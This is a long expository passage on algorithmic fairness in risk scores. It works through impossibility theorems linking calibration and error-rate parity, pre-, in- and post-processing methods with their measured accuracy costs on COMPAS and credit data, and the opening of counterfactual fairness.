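Many tools give a judge a score and leave the threshold open. A developer might hope to avoid the conflict by never turning the score into a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
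- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two conditions on averages are a relaxed form of equalized odds. They allow the scores of people with the same outcome to be spread differently in the two groups, as long as the averages match.

The proof starts with calibration. Among 100 people in group A with a score of 0.3, there must be 30 with the outcome, and their scores add up to 100 × 0.3 = 30. The same holds at every other score. Adding up all the scores in a group therefore gives the number of people with the outcome, and dividing by the size of the group gives

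average score = base rate.

Now let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. By the other two conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. A group's average score is a mixture of the two, in proportions set by its base rate:

p(A) × y + (1 − p(A)) × x = p(A)

p(B) × y + (1 − p(B)) × x = p(B)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

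(p(A) − p(B)) × (y − x) = p(A) − p(B).

If the base rates are equal, both sides are zero and there is no conflict. If the base rates differ, dividing by their difference leaves y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y, the average score of people with the outcome, must be 1, and x, the average for people without it, must be 0. Everyone with the outcome must then have a score of 1 and everyone without it a score of 0, which means the tool must predict perfectly.

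With the invented base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, suppose that people who turn up have an average score of 0.1 in both groups. Calibration then requires people who miss their date to average 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. A developer can narrow that gap only by bringing the average score of those who turn up closer to zero, which requires better predictions.

This proof holds whether or not the tool uses group membership, even if it assigns scores partly at random and even if the developer knows the exact outcome rate for every combination of recorded facts. The proof uses calibration only to establish that each group's average score equals its base rate. Rush Stewart and colleagues showed in 2024 that the conflict remains under a weaker condition, in which average scores may differ from the base rates as long as they differ by the same amount in both groups.

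Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. If each condition holds to within a small relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does.

This demands more when the groups' base rates are further apart. Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound for calibrated scores. If the groups' average scores for people with the same outcome differ by at most t, then the average distance between a person's score and their outcome (1 or 0) is at most t divided by the difference in base rates. With t at five percentage points, the bound is 0.05/0.30 = 0.17 in the invented court, a demanding standard. With COMPAS's base rates, it is 0.05/0.12 = 0.42. Giving every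 defendant their group's base rate as a score would already produce an average distance of about 0.5, so the theorem leaves some room for tools that nearly satisfy several criteria when base rates are close.

### Conflicts between each pair of criteria

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not apply directly to COMPAS scores, because they are ranks, not probabilities. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a more general result that covers such scores. It concerns sufficiency, independence and separation, with the last two applied to the whole score. Independence requires the score to have the same distribution in every group, and separation requires the same distribution across groups among people with the same outcome. When base rates differ, any two of the three criteria conflict, apart from exceptions that Matsui Smola and Smola state exactly. They credit Solon Barocas and colleagues with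 identifying the conflicts.

| Pair | What satisfies both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only a score that is unrelated to the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only a perfect score |
| Independence and sufficiency | Nothing |

For independence and separation, it is enough to look at flag rates. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate, then

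flag rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR),

and the gap in flag rates equals the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In the repaired table with equal error rates, this is 30 points × (0.6 − 0.2) = 12 points, which is the difference between flagging 40% and 28%. The gap can vanish only if TPR equals FPR, which means that the tool is as likely to flag people who turn up as people who don't. A court that flagged 30% of each group by lottery would meet both criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this pair as inconsistent without mentioning the exception, but a score that is the same for everybody satisfies both.

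The proof for separation and sufficiency adds one step to the proof for calibrated scores. This step replaces each score with the outcome rate among people who have that score, so a COMPAS score of 7 becomes the share of people with a 7 who reoffend. Sufficiency makes this share the same in both groups, so the new score is calibrated within groups. The new score also still satisfies separation, because people with the same old score have the same new one. The earlier proof then applies, and the new score must be 1 for everyone with the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

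When base rates differ, independence and sufficiency conflict even for a perfect tool. Sufficiency requires each score to go with the same outcome rate in both groups, and a group's base rate is the average of these rates across its members. Independence requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, which would make the averages, and so the base rates, equal. Predictive parity is weaker than sufficiency because it covers only flagged people, so the tool with 200 flags per group could satisfy it and still have equal flag rates. That tool violated sufficiency because, among the people it did not flag, 44% of group A and 6% of group B would miss their date.

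The conflict between independence and separation also limits a popular repair, in which developers transform the inputs to remove information about group membership, hoping that any model built on them will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that inputs satisfying both criteria carry no information about the outcome. Developers can still remove some of the group information, but they must either violate the criteria to some degree or lose all predictive power.

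### How the violations add up

The impossibility theorems show that some violation must occur, but they leave open how large it will be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact total. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They then measure two kinds of gap:

- Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome.
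- Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score.

Each gap gets a weight that depends on how many people it concerns and how evenly the two groups are mixed among them. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the weighted gaps satisfy

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × (P(G = A ∣ Y = 1) − P(G = A ∣ Y = 0)).

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between score and outcome. The bracketed term is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. This budget is zero only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, which directly implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

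The identity also works for flags if each person's score is the share of people with the same flag status who have the outcome. In the invented court, that share is 75% for flagged people and 19% for unflagged people. The mean squared error is 0.1653 and the bracket is 0.3297, so the budget is 0.0545. The gap in false positive rates, which a critic like ProPublica would attack, accounts for only 0.0128 of the budget. The remaining 0.0417 comes from the difference in risk between the groups' unflagged members. Predictive parity does not cover unflagged people, so the tool passes that test even though about three-quarters of its measured unfairness is miscalibration.

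Equalising the error rates, as in the first repair, removes the imbalance. But it makes the predictions worse, and the budget, now all miscalibration, rises to 0.0628. Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern when they applied published fairness methods to the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one violation tended to increase both another violation and the total. Penalising a model more heavily for imbalance among reoffenders reduced that imbalance but increased miscalibration by more.

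They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because a more accurate score has a smaller budget. This is true of the total, but it can mislead because the gaps are signed. A violation that hurts group A can cancel one that hurts group B, so the total can be small even when both violations are large. The total also excludes demographic parity, so a perfect court tool has a budget of zero but still flags the groups at very different rates.

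### Outcomes with more than two values

The theorems so far assume an outcome that either occurs or doesn't. Lenders and hospitals often predict an amount instead, and in that case the conflict can disappear. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example that can be pictured as a lender predicting what fraction of a loan each applicant will repay. These fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender knows only whether an applicant will repay more than half, so it predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the rest. Group 1 makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, the groups have the same distribution of repayment.

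One group repays 70% on average and the other 30%, and the predictions are far from perfect. The score is still calibrated, because people with the same prediction repay the same amount on average in both groups. It is also balanced, because people who repay the same amount get the same prediction whichever group they belong to.

The example depends on the lender's one fact, which happens to capture the whole difference between the groups and contains no errors. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns when two conditions hold. The first is that a group's share of the population rises or falls steadily with the outcome. The second is that the average prediction changes no faster than the outcome, so people who repay nearly the same amount get nearly the same prediction on average. The lender's score breaks the second condition because it jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway mark.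 Most predictions fall closer to the average than the actual outcomes do, so the conflict probably persists for many real-world amounts, but a developer has to check that both conditions hold.

### The Pokémon theorem

Auditors often work from a checklist of criteria, but Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can certify fairness. Each criterion compares the two groups' averages of some quantity. If the groups match on every criterion but their data still differ in any way, the average of some other quantity must differ.

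Suppose an auditor compares the average age in two groups and finds that both are 40. Everyone in one group could be 40, while half of the other group is 20 and half is 60. Comparing the average of squared age as well would reveal this difference (1,600 against 2,000), but groups can match on both averages and still differ in some other respect.

The general proof represents each group's data distribution as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, and the difference between two groups as an arrow between their points. Each criterion measures this arrow along one direction, and the groups pass if the arrow has no component in that direction. If the groups differ but pass every criterion on a list, another criterion, aimed along the arrow itself, would detect the whole difference. Equal base rates do not remove this problem, since the groups may differ in other ways.

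The theorem presupposes that fairness means identical distributions of data in both groups. That standard is extreme, because a court tool that flagged nobody would still fail it if one group were older than the other. Someone who believes that fairness consists of equal error rates needs to check only two equations. If an auditor finds a difference in average age, both this person and a defender of calibration can reply that the difference wrongs nobody. Matsui Smola and Smola accept part of this, writing that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the application.

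Finite checklists can also be complete when the data are simple. COMPAS scores take only ten values, so nine comparisons, one at each possible cut-off, are enough to show that two groups have the same distribution of scores. Even with richer data, a few well-chosen criteria can capture most of the difference between groups. In the COMPAS data, the best two criteria left about 10% of the difference between Black and white defendants uncaptured, on a squared measure. Reaching the same level took 12 criteria for one income dataset and 30 for another.

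The paper presents the theorem as the source of the older conflicts between criteria, but its proofs of those conflicts use the arithmetic of averages and don't need the theorem. The theorem is useful in practice as a warning to companies that expect a list of passed tests to prevent anyone from finding another disparity.

### Limits that involve only one criterion

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) looks for limits on fairness that do not depend on a conflict between definitions. Than uses a single measure of disparity, which divides the average loss from errors for everyone outside a group by the average loss for people inside it. A ratio of 1 means equality. Than identifies the task, the amount of data and the type of model as sources of disparity.

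The limit from the task arises when some people are harder to predict than others. Suppose a group makes up 20% of patients, and the best possible diagnostic rule is wrong about 10% of them but only 2% of everyone else. The lowest overall error rate is then 3.6%. Since no rule can bring the group's error rate below 10%, equal error rates would have to be at least 10% for everyone, and a hospital could achieve this only by making other patients' diagnoses worse. If both groups are equally hard to predict, however, the best rule already gives them equal error rates without any loss of accuracy, so Than overstates the theorem in summarising it as meaning that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair".

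The type of model can impose a similar limit. If a developer uses only simple models and none of them captures the pattern in a small group, that group's error rate cannot fall below a certain level, even with unlimited clean data. Here the minimum results from the developer's choices, and a richer model or better inputs can lower it.

Than's theorem about limited data is less convincing. It shows that for any learning method, the expected ratio is at least 1/4 on some task where a perfect rule exists and the records contain no mistakes. But a ratio of 1 is perfect equality, so this bound does not establish any disparity. Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. The bound used for this conclusion limits the accuracy of every learning method, with or without a fairness requirement, so it cannot show how much extra data fairness requires. The informal point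 is sound, since a method has fewer examples of a small group to learn from and will often make less accurate predictions about it.

### What the theorems leave open

These results do not justify replacing algorithms with people, because the same arithmetic applies to human decisions. A judge who relies on instinct also detains some defendants and releases others, which produces the same four counts for each group. Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result applies equally to human decision-makers. Showing that COMPAS violates equalized odds therefore does not show that judges would do better without it. That would require knowing the judges' own error rates.

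The theorems also take the recorded outcome as given, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not examine how the records were produced. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, then part of the gap in the COMPAS base rates, 51% versus 39%, reflects policing. A true record of crime might show closer base rates and a milder conflict, but the theorems cannot establish whether it would.

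The proofs also do not show which criterion to give up. Patty and Penn caution that impossibility theorems show two goals to be incompatible, not just hard to combine. Outside the listed exceptions, better engineering cannot achieve both. This is a problem only for people who think fairness requires both goals. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a choice, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

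How violating a criterion affects people depends on what the flag is used for. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in their false positive rates times the difference between the long and short penalties. If a flag added a year, ProPublica's figures would imply that Black defendants who do not reoffend serve on average 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants who do not reoffend. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and in that case the same gap would give Black defendants more help.

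## Imposing a criterion on a model: methods, approximations and costs

A developer can impose a chosen fairness criterion by changing the training data (pre-processing), the fitting procedure (in-processing) or the finished score (post-processing).

### Changing the data, the training or the score

Pre-processing changes the training records before anyone fits a model to them. The simplest version is reweighting, which makes some cases count for more than others. In the invented court, 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B missed their date, or 35% overall. If absence were unrelated to group, each group would have 350 absentees and 650 people who turned up. A standard scheme weights each record to produce those totals. In group A, absentees get a weight of 350/500 = 0.7 and people who turned up get 650/500 = 1.3. In group B, the weights are 1.75 and 0.81. The weighted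 base rate is then 35% in both groups, so group membership alone no longer predicts the outcome. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, lists two related methods: resampling, which changes how often each kind of case appears in the data, and re-coding the inputs to hide the group.

Reweighting works with almost any fitting procedure, but Ferrara notes that pre-processing methods often lack strong guarantees about how much they reduce accuracy. They don't guarantee a fair model either. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) states this limitation of its own method, which constrains the weights on the training data and not the final classifier. If absentees in group A have missed more earlier dates than absentees in group B, a model fitted to the balanced data will still flag group A's absentees more often. Reweighting also distorts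 the scores, because the model learns from data in which 35% of group B miss their date and so will tend to overstate that group's risk. Amsterdam nevertheless chose reweighting for a model that screened welfare applications.

In-processing changes what the fitting procedure minimises. Instead of minimising prediction error alone, the procedure minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between groups.

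The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary model, and raising it narrows the gap but allows more errors. A developer can also set a hard limit, such as a gap of at most two points, and look for the most accurate model that meets it.

Imposing a fairness criterion can cause little loss of accuracy. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that a penalty cut the error-rate gap on the COMPAS data from 0.242 to 0.130, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%, less than the reported margins of error. But more than half the gap remained, and two other methods in the same comparison lowered accuracy by about eight points and still left gaps above 0.20.

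Post-processing changes how a model's scores become decisions without changing the model, usually by setting a different threshold for each group. A court could do this with COMPAS even though its formula is secret, whereas in-processing requires the ability to retrain the model. But the court must know each person's group when it decides, and discrimination law may forbid using that information.

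*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), the largest test, covers more than 11,000 models on 11 prediction tasks. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model after training could match the best available combinations of accuracy and equal error rates. This is evidence against Ferrara's claim that in-processing typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness because it pursues both at once. Earlier studies had often compared methods that started from different models or stopped at different levels of fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola found something similar to the 2023 result on a smaller scale. At tight tolerances, a popular in-processing method was between 0.95 and 1.89 times as unfair as threshold rules with the same predictive power. For error-rate criteria, then, a developer who is allowed to use group membership has little reason to start with anything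 more complicated than thresholds.

### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues set out the standard way to choose those thresholds. For a lender that wants equality of opportunity, it works as follows:

1. Take past cases with a score, a group and an outcome. At every possible threshold, calculate each group's true positive rate (the share of people who would repay whom the lender approves) and its false positive rate (the share of people who would default whom the lender approves). Plotted against each other, these rates trace one curve per group, known as the ROC curve.
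2. Pick a target, such as approving 80% of the people who would repay. In each group, find the threshold that achieves it.
3. Add up the cost of the errors, repeat for other targets, and keep the cheapest.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups. A single threshold per group can achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves, which plot one rate against the other, cross, and they may not cross at a useful point.

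Hardt and colleagues use a lottery to equalize error rates across groups. A lender sets two thresholds for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and draws lots for the people in between. This produces error rates between those of the two thresholds. By adjusting the odds, the lender can bring a group with more accurate scores down to the ROC curve of a group with less accurate scores. It can't move a group above its own curve, so the shared error rates can be no better than those achievable for the group that the score predicts worst.

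The invented court tool outputs only flags, so the lottery has to work on those. The tool catches 60% of absentees in both groups, with a false positive rate of 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Cancelling group A's flags at random until its false positive rate fell to 5% would leave the tool catching only 15% of that group's absentees. The court therefore has to worsen the decisions for group B. It cancels 11% of group B's flags at random and flags 16% of the group's unflagged members at random. About 17 people lose a flag and about 137 gain one. This produces the equal error rates repair shown in the earlier table. Each of the 137 would have an obvious complaint, because the court flagged them without learning anything new about them.

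Hardt and colleagues support the method with a proof. If the score already contains all the information about the outcome in the inputs and the person's group, no retrained model can beat the best rule built from the score and the group alone. If the score is only close to that ideal, the possible loss is proportional to how far off it is. They still advise investing in better inputs and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

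### What each criterion cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by race as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a loan to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would not have defaulted. For the population as a whole, the 82% threshold corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates.

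| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs the lender almost no profit, but it leaves Black people who would not default much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reverses that pattern and costs the lender 30% of its profit, more than four times as much as equality of opportunity.

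Equalized odds costs the lender almost three times as much as equality of opportunity because the scores predict default best for white people, and the lender can use that extra accuracy under equality of opportunity but not under equalized odds. Equalized odds also makes the lender more cautious, so good customers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account to make the differences easier to see. At the same cut-off, the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%, compared with 18% for default on any account, so a real bank's costs could be quite different.

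### When nearly equal is good enough

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, which few regulators or companies would insist on. Take two groups with base rates of 30% and 25%, and a tool with a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both. Chouldechova's identity gives the false positive rates:

0.30/0.70 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.60 = 17.1%

0.25/0.75 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.60 = 13.3%

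The gap in false positive rates is under four points, and it shrinks further if the developer spreads it over all three measures. With predictive values of 61% and 59% and false negative rates of 41% and 39%, the false positive rates are 16.2% and 14.1%. No measure then differs by more than about two points, which many people would accept. With base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the invented court, the original predictive value and false negative rate would give false positive rates of 40% and 10%. Spreading that gap over the three measures would still leave large differences.

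In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied how often such near-solutions exist by counting the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that fit given base rates. On their grid, the number rose from 3,640 with exact equality to 199,314 with a margin of ten points. A margin of five points was often enough when base rates differed by up to ten points, and sometimes when they differed by 20. Near-solutions were most common when base rates were close to 50%.

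They also derived a formula for an easier version of the problem, with overall accuracy in place of predictive value. If the margin is m and the base rates differ by d, where d is at least 2m, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that satisfy the three criteria is

4m/d − 4m²/d².

For a five-point margin, this share is 75% when base rates differ by 20 points and 56% when they differ by 30, as in the invented court. These shares include tools that are no better than guessing, so they show what is arithmetically possible, not how easily a developer can find a good model.

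Bell and colleagues then examined five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and American census records. They asked whether it was possible to select a group of people, 30% of them wrongly, that met all three criteria within a small margin. This was possible for at least some list sizes in 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute. One of the three exceptions was a German exam on which 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the outcome.

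This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the program that picked the people could see their outcomes. It shows that a fair list exists, but a real tool has to find one using only the inputs. Bell and colleagues say that how to find a model that can do this remains an open question.

They also found that the criteria are easier to meet when fewer people are selected, and attribute this to higher predictive values at the top of the ranking. In the diabetes data, solutions still existed for lists of 5% to 10% of patients, even though 90% of women and 45% of men had the outcome. A less encouraging reason is that a tool that selects very few people has false positive rates near zero in both groups, so the rates are within a few percentage points of each other however it chooses them. Rates of 4% and 1% pass a five-point test even though one group's members are four times as likely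 to be wrongly selected, so the ratio should be checked as well as the difference in points.

### Trading one violation against another

If some violation has to remain, a developer can choose how large it is and which criterion it affects. In *Beyond Impossibility*, Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) train models with a penalty on the worst violation of separation or of sufficiency, whichever is larger. They apply sufficiency to the decision, not the score. The penalty stops a developer from perfecting one criterion while the other gets much worse. They report a better balance between the two criteria than existing methods achieved on four datasets, including COMPAS.

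By this standard, the repair that equalizes error rates makes the invented court's tool worse. The original tool's largest gap is 24 points, between the 33% of unflagged people in group A who miss their date and the 10% in group B. After the repair, the largest gap is 32 points, between predictive values of 75% and 43%. Gultchin and colleagues suggest asking likewise whether COMPAS violates sufficiency more than it has to, given its accuracy and its error-rate gaps.

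*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for adjusting scores that a model has already produced. The method calculates how to shift each group's scores to satisfy calibration, equal average scores among people with the outcome, or equal average scores among people without it. It then blends the three shifts in proportions the user chooses. Zehlike and colleagues tested it on simulated data, COMPAS and product rankings from the online shop Zalando. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues had earlier concluded that developers should pick one criterion, because combining calibration with even one relaxed error-rate condition amounts to randomising some predictions. Zehlike and colleagues reply that the law often requires a balance between competing interests. Their method makes that balance explicit, but users still have to justify the proportions they choose.

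Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, keep both of the properties at issue in the COMPAS dispute by requiring the score to be calibrated within each group and the decision to have equal error rates across groups, with one cut-off for everybody. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because they apply both requirements to the same output.

A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score if, in each group, flagged people have an outcome rate at or above the cut-off and unflagged people have a rate below it. The repaired court tool qualifies:

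| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for flagged people | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Score for unflagged people | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| False positive rate at a cut-off of 0.40 | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate at a cut-off of 0.40 | 40% | 40% |

The scores are calibrated within each group and the error rates match, but Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that they give up predictive parity. In group B, the people scored 0.43 are a mixture of about 143 whose risk was 75% under the original tool and about 137 whose risk was 10%. The developer knows the difference and withholds it from the judge. Whether the error rates match also depends on the cut-off, since a judge who preferred 0.50 would flag 400 people in group A and nobody in group B.

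Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm looks for the most accurate calibrated score that also yields equal error rates across groups. They report that it removes the error-rate gaps in COMPAS while keeping calibration. In a lending test, it produced more profit for the lender and more loans for creditworthy applicants than deleting the sensitive inputs did. Such a score doesn't always exist, but more informative inputs make one more likely.

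### Large costs in Broward County, small ones elsewhere

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much additional crime results from imposing fairness criteria on detention decisions. If all violent crimes are equally harmful and all detentions are equally harmful, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above a single cut-off. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates generally require a different cut-off for each race, so the court must detain some people below the single best cut-off and release some above it. Different cut-offs can be necessary even when base rates are equal, if one group has more members at the extremes of risk.

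They fitted their own model of violent reoffending to 3,377 defendants from Broward County, without race as an input, and imagined a court that detains 30% of them. The safest rule would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table compares three fairness criteria with that rule.

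| Criterion | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The estimates count only arrests within two years and leave out any long-term effects of detention. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also selected defendants using the kind of follow-up rule that Barenstein later showed can add extra reoffenders to a sample.

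Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places:

- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, for 500 people at risk of returning to jail
- housing inspections in San Jose, California, which has more than 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties
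- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, from yearly cohorts of about 300,000
- a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 school funding requests on the website DonorsChoose

Rodolfa and colleagues aimed for equal true positive rates, so that people in need had the same chance of getting help whatever their group. The gaps were large before any correction. In Johnson County, the chosen models had true positive rates 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group using past data, then tested the thresholds on later cases. The gaps shrank substantially, and the predictive value changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

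Part of the disagreement comes from the units used. Suppose 170 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime, and the safest rule detains 300 people, including 90 of the 170. The other 80 go on to offend. A 9% rise in violent crime is about seven more crimes, which lowers the predictive value among detainees from 30% to about 27.6%. By Rodolfa and colleagues' measure, that is a loss of two or three points. This is still more than they found, but the contrast is much smaller.

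The studies also tested different criteria. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not estimate the loss from requiring equal true positive rates, and in the credit study the choice of criterion alone changed the cost more than fourfold.

The rest depends on how many people trade places and how much their risks differ. If a programme drops a person with a 50% risk to make room for one with a 48% risk, it loses almost nothing. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this is typical of short lists, because people with real needs are common just above and just below a high cut-off. In Broward County, achieving demographic parity meant closing a gap between 40% and 18%, which required replacing 17% of the detainees. Rodolfa and colleagues also suggest that the loss grows when a model predicts much worse for one group, since the cut-offs then have to move further.

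Both explanations are plausible, but Rodolfa and colleagues present them as hypotheses. When they varied the length of the Johnson County list, the predictive value stayed essentially the same, which does not support the first explanation. Their result is good evidence about programmes that hand out scarce help, but much weaker evidence about detention, where the list is long and a wrongful selection puts someone in jail.

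### What newer tests add

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that neither study generalises. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies post-processing in eight domains and reports the effect on accuracy in five of them. On the FairGround benchmark, post-processing cut the gap in selection rates by 96% to 97% for all three models. One, a random forest, lost one point of accuracy, while the other two lost about 15 and 16 points. On American medical survey data, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points. On COMPAS and a set of census tasks, the loss was 3.5 points or less, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate. On a student dataset, one model lost almost eight points and its gap widened.

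No type of model had the smallest loss in every case, so a developer has to measure the loss on the data at hand. The losses also include the effect of switching to a different decision objective, so they cannot be attributed to the fairness criterion alone.

Average accuracy also does not show which groups a fairness method makes worse off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites earlier work on image and language models in which fairness methods narrowed gaps by harming the best-off group without helping the worst-off. Matsui Smola and Smola's results show how requiring equal error rates can do this. They measure a decision's predictive power as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. On COMPAS, the best thresholds reached 0.37 for one racial group and 0.31 for the other, while the best rule with equal error rates reached 0.31 for both. Equalizing error rates therefore lowered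 predictive power for one group without raising it for the group that was harder to predict. The same happened on every random split of all three of their datasets.

A developer can avoid that choice if predictions for the worse-served group can be improved. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, argues that a trade-off is unavoidable only when the most accurate model makes unequal errors and nothing can make it more accurate for that group. It cites projects that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. In Than's hospital example, a new test that worked better for the harder-to-diagnose group would narrow the gap without making anyone else's diagnosis worse.

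## Counterfactual fairness: how the causal definition works

Reducing disparities between group averages can be unfair to individuals. When the invented court equalized its error rates by lottery, an unflagged person in group B had a 16% chance of being flagged, while an unflagged person in group A with the same record had no chance. Individual fairness rules this out by comparing people instead of groups. Counterfactual fairness goes further and compares each person with the person they would have been in another group.

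### Similar people, similar predictions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined individual fairness as a condition on distances. Let M(x) be the chances that a tool gives person x of each possible decision. For every two people x and y, the tool must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The distance d(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how different two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how differently the tool treats them. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

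This condition rules out most hard thresholds. Two applicants with credit scores of 619 and 621 are nearly identical, but a cut-off of 620 refuses one and approves the other. The lender would have to raise the chance of approval gradually as scores rise. A tool that gives everyone the same chance always meets the condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the qualifying tool that minimizes its operator's loss.

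Dwork and colleagues admit that obtaining the distance d is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it. In Chouldechova and Roth's SAT example, a fair distance between two applicants would have to account for tutors and repeated attempts. Dwork and colleagues mention that some colleges add points to the scores of disadvantaged applicants, which amounts to choosing a different distance.

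Loftus, Russell and colleagues write in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that individual fairness replaces the problem of defining fairness with one of defining a fair metric. Kusner and Loftus give the example of an algorithm that shows job advertisements and should treat people alike whatever their sexual orientation. One in five people from sexual or gender minorities report discrimination in hiring, promotion and pay, so two equally able people may have different work records. A metric based on those records would classify them as dissimilar.

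To judge whether similar people are treated similarly, Kusner and Loftus propose comparing each person with a counterfactual version of themselves. If a gay applicant has a thinner CV because an employer refused him a promotion for being gay, the right comparison is with the CV he would have had if he were straight. Nobody can observe that CV, so the analyst needs a model of how people come to have the records they do.

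### Causal graphs and structural equations

Three years before their *Nature* comment, Kusner and Loftus set out the formal definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), written with Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva. The paper describes a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can see the car and the driver's race but not how aggressive the driver is.

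A causal graph of this story has arrows from race to car colour, from aggressiveness to car colour, and from aggressiveness to accidents. Each variable also has a structural equation, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes. The background variables, written U, are unmeasured causes that the model does not explain, such as aggressiveness here.

With invented numbers, the equations could be

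X = 2G + U

Y = 100U

where X is the redness of the car on a numerical scale, G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and Y is the yearly cost of the driver's accidents in dollars. Suppose that the groups are the same size and that aggressiveness has an average of 3 and a variance of 1 in both.

Each equation works in one direction, from causes to effect. To model an intervention on a variable, the analyst replaces its equation with a fixed value. Repainting a car replaces the equation for X, the car's color, and leaves U and Y unchanged, so it causes no accidents. Drivers of redder cars still cost insurers more on average, because aggressive drivers tend to choose redder cars and have more accidents. An ordinary predictive model learns this correlation without identifying its cause.

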